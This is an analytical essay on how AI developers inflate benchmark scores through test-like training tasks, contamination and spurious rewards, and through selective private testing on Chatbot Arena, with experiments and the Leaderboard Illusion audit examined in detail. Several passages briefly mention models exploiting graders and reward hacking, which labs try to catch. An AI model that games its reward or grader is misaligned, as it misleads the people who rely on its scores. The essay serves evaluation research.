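Sutskever's argument has two premises: developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, and the resulting skill carries over poorly to other work. The Heron example shows why the argument needs both. Spreadsheets make up 60% of DeskTest but 20% of customers' work. When Heron's maker spent all 3,000 tasks on spreadsheets, Heron gained 30 points on spreadsheets and nothing on email and calendars, so it gained 12 points more on DeskTest than on customers' work. If half of the spreadsheet gain had carried over to email and calendars, the gains would have been 24 and 18 points, a gap of six. If all of it had carried over, both gains would have been 30. The gap would also have vanished if spreadsheets had made up the same share of DeskTest as of customers' work.

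Barber and Denain provide the broadest testimony on the premise about developers' choices. They interviewed 18 people who worked at environment startups, leading labs, and newer, smaller labs, nine on calls and nine in writing. The published quotations are anonymous.

Several remarks suggest benchmarks influence training. A startup founder described the earlier, simpler programming environments as SWE-bench Verified tasks. A researcher at a newer lab thought the best people to write training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". Barber and Denain also point to Prime Intellect, which publishes its environments and offers bounties for new ones, some of them based on prominent benchmarks. These bounties are public, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motives.

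Other remarks suggest that customers' needs shape training tasks. The same founder said that programming environments were becoming more like a real engineer's workplace, with a project tracker and a code editor. Another founder expected training on office work to grow because labs concentrate on what is valuable and quantifiable. This second remark is hard to interpret, because a skill that is easy to quantify appeals to a lab whether it wants to serve customers or report high benchmark scores at a model's launch.

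The supplier's employee estimated 10 or 20 requests for training environments for each benchmark request, but this was a guess about only one startup. The ratio is also little help in judging whether training tasks come to resemble benchmarks, since a training environment can imitate a benchmark or be unrelated to one. Suppliers also know little about how their products are used after delivery. One founder found it hard to say even whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to produce example solutions.

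Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, was more direct, writing in *2025 LLM Year in Review* in December 2025 that teams in AI labs "inevitably construct environments adjacent" to the areas that benchmarks cover. He reasoned that a benchmark is almost by definition a set of tasks with checkable answers, which is what reinforcement learning needs. This makes benchmarks easy to imitate, but it also makes a resemblance between training tasks and a benchmark weak evidence of imitation, because two teams that need checkable programming tasks may independently collect bug fixes with tests from GitHub.

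Academic researchers have sometimes gone further and trained models on the benchmarks themselves. *Endless Terminals* (2026), which presents a way to generate training tasks automatically, notes that some earlier projects risked overfitting by training on fixed evaluation benchmarks. Benchmarks had at most a few hundred suitable tasks, but building new tasks by hand was expensive.

If researchers' promotions depend on leaderboard rank, as Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, has said, they have a motive to make training tasks resemble benchmarks. His remark is reported in *Edwin Chen on AI Data Quality*, a third party's summary of an interview. In *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), an episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, he called optimising for LM Arena "basically optimizing for clickbait". Chen is in a position to know, because Surge works with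 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. But he also sells the judgement of human experts, which labs will value more if they distrust leaderboards.

This testimony makes it likely that benchmarks influence the choice of training tasks at some labs. It doesn't show how often this happens or how many points it adds to scores. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and none of their published remarks describes a lab ordering tasks that imitate a named benchmark. Estimating either figure would require the labs' orders and training mixes, but according to *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), the principles behind leading labs' environments remain "largely undisclosed". *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, calls the apparent gains an "unknown mixture" of real ability, contamination and benchmaxxing.

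### Does the training carry over?

Sutskever said it was "super obvious" that models generalise far worse than people, but he gave no measurement. His argument about benchmarks depends only on the weaker claim that training improves performance on the benchmark more than on other work.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, a startup founder, partly supported him, saying that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities. Published results for agents that work in a terminal, a window for typed commands, are more encouraging. *Tmax* (2026) trained models on 13,565 terminal environments and found that they also improved on SWE-bench Verified and on AIME, a mathematics competition. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) also found improvement on SWE-bench, although its training tasks did not target that benchmark. *ReTerm* (2026) raised a small open model's score by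 14.6 points on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 13.2 on SWE-bench Verified, and the model also improved on four benchmarks less similar to its training tasks.

These results show that a model can improve at kinds of tasks it hasn't practised. They don't settle the dispute, because they only compare one benchmark with another. A model that has learned to satisfy automatic graders may score better on every benchmark and still leave users with bugs that keep coming back. Experiments that deliberately train models toward a test address the question more directly.

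Training also seems to carry over better when the tasks are well made. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* discarded the poor environments in Tmax, keeping fewer than 30%, and improved the grading. The average gain from training was then 106% larger on one terminal benchmark and 30% larger on another. Some of the weakness that Sutskever attributes to models may therefore come from badly made tasks, which developers can fix.

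### Developers' replies

Labs do have people who try to keep benchmark scores accurate. In an online discussion of security holes in benchmarks, an anonymous commenter who claimed to work at OpenAI wrote that the company blocks searches for answers, closes loopholes and reads models' outputs to catch unexpected exploits. The commenter said OpenAI could report higher scores on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench without breaking the benchmarks' rules, but chooses not to. The same person credited Anthropic with a similar effort for its Sonnet 4.6 model. Anthropic used a model to flag answers that might come from contamination, and scored them zero if a human reviewer agreed.

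The comment is weak evidence about how labs behave in general. Readers can't confirm the commenter's identity, and an employee has an interest in the company's reputation. But the commenter describes specific precautions and admits that testing many versions of a model leaves some bias that is hard to correct for exactly. Barber and Denain's interviews also give the comment some support, because labs that prioritize robustness against reward hacking when they buy environments evidently care about loopholes.

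However, the precautions mostly concern what a model does during a test or how it earns its reward, while Sutskever was talking about which skills developers choose to train. Heron's maker could block every search for DeskTest's answers and repair every grader, and still have made all 3,000 training tasks about spreadsheets.

A lab could notice such a bias with good internal tests of real work, but these may fail too. In the same podcast appearance, Chen described a leading lab whose models had got worse for six to twelve months without anyone knowing.

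## Controlled experiments: what training toward a test does

Controlled experiments can measure how much training toward a benchmark raises the score and how much of that gain carries over to other work, two questions the interviews left unanswered.

### When seeing the test makes no difference

Many academic benchmarks come with a training set from the same source as the test questions. Developers may practise on the training set, and people take a good score on the unseen test as a sign that the model has learned something general. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked this by breaking the rule on purpose. (This is a different team from the Chen, Zhang and Hardt of *Leaderboard Incentives*.) They trained one copy of a model on the training set and another on the test questions themselves, and then gave both copies the test. Their measure, the Oracle Performance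 Gap (OPG), is the lead of the copy that trained on the test, as a share of its own score:

OPG = (score after training on the test − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test

If the two scores are 80% and 60%, the gap is 25%.

The main experiments used two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (weights). The four benchmarks were GSM8K (school maths word problems), MATH and DeepScaler (competition maths problems), and HeadQA (questions from Spanish medical exams). With reinforcement learning, the gap was between −0.8% and 1.1% in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the results for the larger model. Its last column is for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers.

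| Benchmark | Before training | RL on training set | RL on test | OPG, RL | OPG, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% | 32.01% |

A gap near zero is a bad sign for the benchmark, even though it means that cheating gained nothing. A held-out test should separate models that have learned a skill from models that have learned the questions, and here both kinds of training produced the same score. Even if a developer could prove that it never touched the test items, a buyer would learn little about how the model handles anything less familiar than the training set.

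The gap alone doesn't show that the learning was shallow. A child who understands long division will do equally well in the exam whichever exercises they practised. The gap also tends to be small when training helps little. On MATH, even the copy that trained on the test gained only 5.2 points, so the gap could not have exceeded about 7% unless the training set had made the model worse. On DeepScaler the same limit was 16%, which makes the measured gap of 0.66% more convincing. The limit on HeadQA seems higher still, but the starting scores for both models match, to two decimals, the scores that Chen and colleagues give for supervised training on the test, so one set may be a copying error.

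The supervised results are a poor comparison because supervised training damaged the model. It scored 42.0% on MATH after supervised training on the training set and 64.2% after supervised training on the test set, both below its starting score.

The team ran three stress tests for weaknesses that the main scores might hide. In one, they sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of the 7B model on each level. The copies' averages over all levels lay between 78.6% and 80.1%. On the hardest problems, however, the copy trained on the easiest level scored 52%, while the copy trained on those same hardest problems scored 64%. On other problems of the same difficulty, a copy trained on the hardest level scored 52.5%, against 50% for the untrained model. Seeing the questions in training therefore seemed to matter at the hardest level, but averaging in the easier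 problems hid the effect.

In another experiment, they trained each model on 2,000 problems that were similar in meaning, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distance from the training material. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the closest set and 1.25 on the fourth, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. The shrinking gain is more believable than the loss at the end, because 2.5 points on a set of 80 problems is only two problems.

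The last test changed the rules of mathematics. A problem might state that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and only answers that followed the new rule counted as correct. The 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones, while the 3B model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite memorised rules instead of reasoning. But they don't report how the models scored on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so the training may not have caused the drop.

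### Giving every model the same preparation

Chen and colleagues controlled the training they compared, but outsiders seldom know how much test practice the models released by companies have had. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, got around this by giving every model so much of the same practice that earlier differences stopped mattering. They introduced the term "training on the test task" and regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

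One study compared 56 base models (models that have not yet been turned into chat assistants) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. It grouped them by whether they were released before or after November 2023, because technical reports from about that time began to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into pre-training. For the same amount of pre-training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems before GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar practice.

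Models with more pre-training computation still scored higher after this much fine-tuning, so it did not erase all real differences between models. The team also created an artificial advantage to test whether the method would remove it. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K. After further training for both groups, the difference was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

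Another experiment helps to distinguish practice from leaked questions. The usual scoring for the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this scoring, older and newer models differed by at most 1.2 points. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag on the same questions. The reverse change on MMLU cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8, so the newer models were mainly better at answering questions in the multiple-choice format.

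The adjustment also changed rankings. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 for the computation used to train them, while the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. After it, all three families followed nearly the same curve. The team measured progress since November 2023 as the improvement in the best score available for a given amount of computation, and the adjustment shrank that improvement to about a sixth of its original size.

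Newer models may still have been more useful. The comparison holds computation fixed, but companies were also using more of it. Newer models were often smaller too, which made them cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion. A customer may also prefer a model that can do a task without further training.

Equal preparation is also what *Leaderboard Incentives* proposes, under the name tune-before-test. One practical obstacle is that it requires suitable training data for every benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the supervised examples with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no such data. After this preparation, the model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, were much more similar to each other than before.

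### Putting test questions into training

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on actual test questions, some word for word and some reworded, whereas those earlier experiments used related material that did not come from the test. A reworded question counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the original. They trained on half of each benchmark and used the other half to check whether the model had only memorised.

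The main model was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose training data is public. MuSR tests reasoning about long stories, MBPP tests simple Python programming, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. Each pair of scores in the table is for the half of each test that the model trained on and the half that it didn't. The results for rewording are from the most successful kind.

| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies | Reworded copies | Related benchmark, before and after reworded copies |
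|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9%, 87.3% | 87.5%, 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0%, 48.8% | 55.1%, 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4%, 43.4% | 39.2%, 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |

On MuSR, Olmo improved by more than 20 points on questions it had never seen, so memorized answers can't explain the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak, because the one tested was so hard that Olmo scored little better than chance on it before and after training. The solutions in the training material also came from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the gain may come from ordinary teaching in how to solve such stories.

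The result was different on MBPP, where exact copies mostly helped with the questions the model had trained on, while reworded copies raised scores on both halves of the test and added almost 12 points on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. A developer who trained on the reworded copies would have inflated the MBPP score and probably also taught the model some programming. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo's reinforcement learning data already contained at least 49.5% of the test word for word. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

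These doses were much larger than a developer would take in by accident. To test a more realistic dose, the researchers estimated from Olmo's data that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are reworded duplicates of any given MBPP question. They applied this rate to half of MuSR, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the models outscored copies trained only on ordinary examples on the unseen half, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. More than half of Olmo's lead arose because the copy trained on ordinary examples had got worse since the fifth pass. The rate was also unrealistic for MuSR, because it was estimated from MBPP and the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR questions in Olmo's data.

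How common such duplicates seem depends on how broadly one defines them. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo's later-stage training data and 1% of its pre-training data, and found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. But MBPP asks for common functions, such as one that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain these. Filters help little with either benchmark. The best published method that the team tried removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

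It also matters when in training a model sees the test questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes small models, of up to 344 million parameters, trained from scratch on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of the MATH benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies because of superficial memorisation. However, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found that models can forget even questions they have seen 144 times if enough other training data follows. The amount needed was more than five times what the "Chinchilla" rule recommends for a model's size, and many modern models get that much. *The Contamination Paradox* accepts both findings, so a leak can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Test-like tasks in reinforcement learning come near the end of training, so the model has less time to forget them than a web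 page it saw at the beginning.

### Rewards that should teach nothing

In 2025 a series of odd results cast doubt on whether maths benchmarks could show that a training method worked. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding wrong answers by about 24. A researcher who tried a new reward on this model and saw a 20-point gain could easily have credited the reward. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2, models from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, spurious rewards like these often produced no gain.

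Shao and colleagues argue that the training strengthened a useful habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* treats this as crucial to the explanation.

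Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of how GRPO, the training algorithm, limits changes to a word's probability. GRPO compares several answers to each question and pushes the probability of each word up in the better-rewarded answers and down in the others. With random rewards, these pushes should cancel out, but GRPO ignores a push once it has changed a word's probability by more than a set proportion. Suppose the limit is 20%. For a word with a probability of 10%, upward pushes stop counting at 12% and downward pushes at 8%. For a word with a probability of 90%, downward pushes stop counting at 72%, but upward pushes always count because the upper limit would be 108%. On balance, words that were already likely become more likely.

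*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that Qwen's training data included the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. It never did so on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark. The researchers then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, while random and inverted rewards did not.

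The completions are strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data, but they don't show that random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers. The problems in the arithmetic experiment were not only new but also of a different kind, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long calculations. *Mirage or Method?*, presented at ICLR 2026, supports this reading. It found that many of the odd results appear only when a model is already good at the task, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also works on harder tasks.

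Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems from outside the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data and traced the effect of random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the model's answers are. But the model could still have memorised the test problems, even if the training problems were clean. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation by locating layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and a model that had merely started to write more code would also improve on some questions in this way. A cleaner experiment would give random rewards to two copies of a model with the same code-writing habit, only one of which had seen MATH-500.

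Under either explanation, a Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a new training method works. The version of *Spurious Rewards* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still attributes the gains to GRPO's bias and the code-writing habit, and the team advises researchers to test their methods on several families of models.

### Baselines, seeds and settings

Some of the gains on Qwen may not have required any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with the default prompt. If changing the prompt raises the score nearly as much as training with a new reward, the starting score was too low to be a fair baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who rechecked several papers on reinforcement learning, argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model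 with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

Luck can also inflate scores. Models usually choose their words partly at random, with the random choices determined by a number called the seed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reran nine models 20 times each on small maths benchmarks, changing only the seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. AIME 2024, a popular benchmark, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 runs will be about nine points above the average, so a researcher who published only that run could report a large improvement from a method that did nothing.

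The scores also depended on the prompt's format, the sampling settings, and even the hardware and software that ran the model. When the researchers retested published methods under the same conditions, most of the reinforcement learning methods improved scores only modestly, far less than originally claimed. Gains from supervised fine-tuning carried over better to other tests, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues' results suggest. The quality of the written answers that a model imitates may explain much of the difference.

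### From the laboratory to a company's model

These experiments show that training toward a test can inflate scores, and they measure the inflation for a given model and amount of training. Researchers can also test remedies, because they know what effect they introduced. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, for example, created an advantage and then removed it. More of this training, or a more susceptible benchmark, might inflate scores more than the experiments measured.

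These experiments don't show what any company did. Suppose Heron beats a rival by ten points on a test like MuSR. Training on reworded test questions gave Spiesberger and colleagues' models a lead of about that size, so it could explain Heron's lead, but so could a better model or a more generous harness. Choosing between these explanations requires facts about Heron itself. Researchers sometimes have such facts about real models, including one that was trained on rephrased questions from the science benchmark GPQA.

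The models in the experiments that added test material had at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models memorise more readily, so the effect could be stronger in commercial models, but more training after a leak could weaken it. The same uncertainty applies to experiments on users' votes, such as fine-tuning a model on Chatbot Arena data.

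## Audit of a live leaderboard: private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by users' votes. Anyone can type a prompt on its website, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its organisers later renamed it LMArena and then Arena, and it is now a company. New prompts arrive every day and there is no fixed list of questions for developers to memorise, so the ranking should be harder to game than a benchmark like MMLU.

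In April 2025, however, a team led by researchers at Cohere accused the site of favouring a few large developers. LMArena disputed most of the findings. Both sides had something at stake, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and LMArena depends on people trusting it.

### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would make a poor rating because it depends on the opponents. A weak model can win most of its votes if it meets only weaker ones. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rate players in games and sports. It gives each AI model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

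P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The site then finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. To get the published rating, it multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes.

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The method puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. A is then 200 points above C, so A should win 76% of the votes between them, although voters have never compared the two directly.

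This prediction can fail if the votes aren't a fair sample. If A met B mostly on programming questions and B met C mostly on poetry, A's predicted lead over C may be wrong for both subjects. If A's maker privately tested ten versions and published the one with the luckiest votes, A's rating is too high.

Luck matters less as votes accumulate. Against equally good opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

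### Looking for unreleased models

The audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), drew on about 2 million votes and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Most of these records didn't include private tests, because the Arena removes them from the data it publishes. The researchers therefore ran a script that collected 5,864 pairings from the website between January and March 2025, about 150 a day.

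The script asked the anonymous models "Who are you?" and sometimes also asked who had trained them. The Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the question also kept the script from affecting the ratings. As a further precaution, the script voted only for ties.

The researchers used the answers to attribute 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Four more came from Cohere, which had entered them for the audit's experiments. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, bringing its total to 43. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, and they couldn't identify the makers of 14 models.

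Models don't always identify their maker correctly. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and another company's model built on Meta's Llama might name Meta as its maker. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta are also based on four or fewer answers each. But these seven models had matching codenames, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", and LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply to the audit.

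The researchers established that Meta tested the 27 variants just before it launched its Llama 4 models. They never saw the private scores, so they couldn't check whether Meta released the variant with the highest one. They also couldn't tell how many of the 27 were versions of the same model. The abstract of the version at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, no longer names Meta. It describes one provider that tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place.

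The audit also cites rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI on November 20, and Google again on November 21 with a different version. Singh and colleagues reason that nobody develops a new model in a week, so Google was probably testing several in parallel. Their inference is plausible, but it doesn't show that Google used Arena scores to choose between them.

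### Was private testing a secret?

Singh and colleagues call private testing an "unstated policy" that benefited preferred companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its policy on March 1, 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for.

Private testing was indeed public knowledge. In a blog post of April 30, 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the rule that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. But the passage he quoted doesn't mention testing several variants of a model, and LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that this was allowed. A developer could therefore have read about private tests without realising that it could enter a dozen variants and publish one.

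Cohere's researchers had learned this only after they asked the organisers, in November 2024, why their model Aya Expanse appeared in so few votes. LMArena countered that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That shows Cohere had access once it knew to ask, but other small developers may not have known to ask.

Private tests were certainly common. In LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the organisers counted more than 300 of them, alongside more than 400 public models.

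### How much does choosing the best variant add?

The audit reports conflicting simulated gains from private testing. A summary box in the revised text gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 from testing 20. The appendix supports the lower figure, which makes the 100-point figure unreliable. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, the appendix's formula gives a gain of about 45 points for ten variants and 51 for 20. The NeurIPS abstract gives no simulated gain.

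LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. By its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain fades to zero as new users vote.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. If 50 variants are identical and their scores differ only by luck, the standard error of 6.3 points implies that the highest score will be about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure of 11. For its larger figures, the audit assumes that voters really do prefer some variants to others.

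Suppose again that the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each. The highest-scoring variant will score about 42 points above the average. About four of these points come from luck. Fresh votes will remove those four and leave the other 38.

LMArena is therefore right that the luck fades. It also argues that a lasting gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. But such a gain still favours developers who test many variants, and it measures popularity with the Arena's voters, which isn't always the same as ability. (The 38 points are only an illustration, because nobody outside the companies knows how much real variants differ.)

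These figures also overstate the effect of luck because they treat each variant's luck as independent. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead must be to show convincingly that a developer has a better model than its rival. In their scenarios, 27 related variants raise the required lead by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how similar the related variants are. The calculation assumes that the developer had all the variants ready before seeing any scores, so it doesn't apply if Meta built later variants in response to earlier votes.

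### The test with real votes

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena they were identical, and compared two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. The table gives the margins of error above and below each score.

| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Other models in between |
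|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the expected statistical noise, and complained that the researchers had left out the margins of error, which the revised text includes. The noise explanation is correct. With margins this wide, two identical models differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable.

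Even so, Cohere could have published the score of 1069 and withdrawn the 1052, which would have put the same model ahead of four more competitors. But with this much noise, choosing the higher score from two identical copies adds only about six points on average.

The margins for the two different versions also overlap, but voters probably did prefer one of them. If these are the usual 95% margins, the 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The researchers had picked both versions as strong candidates for release, so a company in the same position could have gained from using Arena scores to choose between them. But this was a single pair, and the paper describes the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained, so the typical gain may be smaller.

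Small differences in rank mean little even without private testing. Yang and Chen checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed benchmarks. Only three were statistically significant, and that count makes no allowance for hidden variants.

### Who gets the data

Private tests give a developer users' prompts as well as scores, because the Arena sends those prompts to the developer's model. When Cohere increased its variants from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

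Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, based on the number of votes each model took part in. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had received an estimated 29.7%. Open-source models, which have more permissive licences and which the audit counts separately, had received 8.9%.

LMArena objected to the last of these figures, saying that open models made up 40.9% and that the audit had left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the audit's two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure, so the disagreement is about which models to call open.

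The audit's evidence on how often models appeared is weaker. On their busiest days, a Google model and an OpenAI model each took part in 34% of the pairings the script collected, while no model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI exceeded about 3%. The OpenAI figure comes from only 100 pairings on one day. Each figure is also a developer's highest for any model on any day, so having more models inflates it, just as picking the best of several private variants inflates a score. The audit has a coauthor at the Allen Institute, which also has models on the leaderboard. LMArena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often, to improve the experience for users.

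The prompts could help a developer because users repeat themselves. In a sample from Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

To measure the value of Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same amount of material, varying the share that came from Arena conversations. They then had each copy answer ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were better than those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

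| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed benchmark with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain of that size on the Arena.

LMArena is right about this. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the Arena's, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show how users would vote on a model trained specifically on Arena data. If votes had shifted as much as GPT-4o's verdicts, the model would have gained about 200 rating points, more than three times the roughly 56-point gap between first and 20th place in the data Hays and colleagues used.

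The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the benefit was specific to the Arena, because a model can get better at conversation in general without answering more exam questions correctly. A second test of conversation, with prompts from another source, would have been more informative.

The experiment still makes it likely that Arena data helps a model give the kind of answer Arena users ask for. It doesn't show that any company trained on the data, although the Arena shares conversations from private tests with developers so they can improve their models.

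### Models that disappeared

The audit reports that LMArena "silently" retired 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The researchers counted a model as retired if it averaged ten or fewer votes between March 3 and April 23, 2025.

The figure of 205 appears to be a mistake. The audit's percentages of inactive proprietary, open-weight and open-source models produce a total of 205 only if they include models on the official list. Without those, about 167 models disappeared without notice, still more than two thirds of the total. Open models were modestly more likely to be inactive than proprietary ones (about 88% compared with 80%).

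A retired model keeps its old results, which can mislead if users' questions change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was unusually good at Russian but was retired in 2023 would now be rated too low, and the models compared with it would have slightly wrong ratings too.

Singh and colleagues simulated model retirement with four models and two kinds of task, and the final ranking changed when one model left before the mix of tasks shifted. But they gave the models extreme differences in skill, with one model beating another 90% of the time on one task and only 20% on the other. The simulation therefore shows that retirements can change a ranking, but not how much they changed the Arena's.

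### The Arena's rules since the audit

LMArena had already promised stricter rules before the audit appeared. In a April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters. In its reply to the audit, LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had 2,000 fresh votes.

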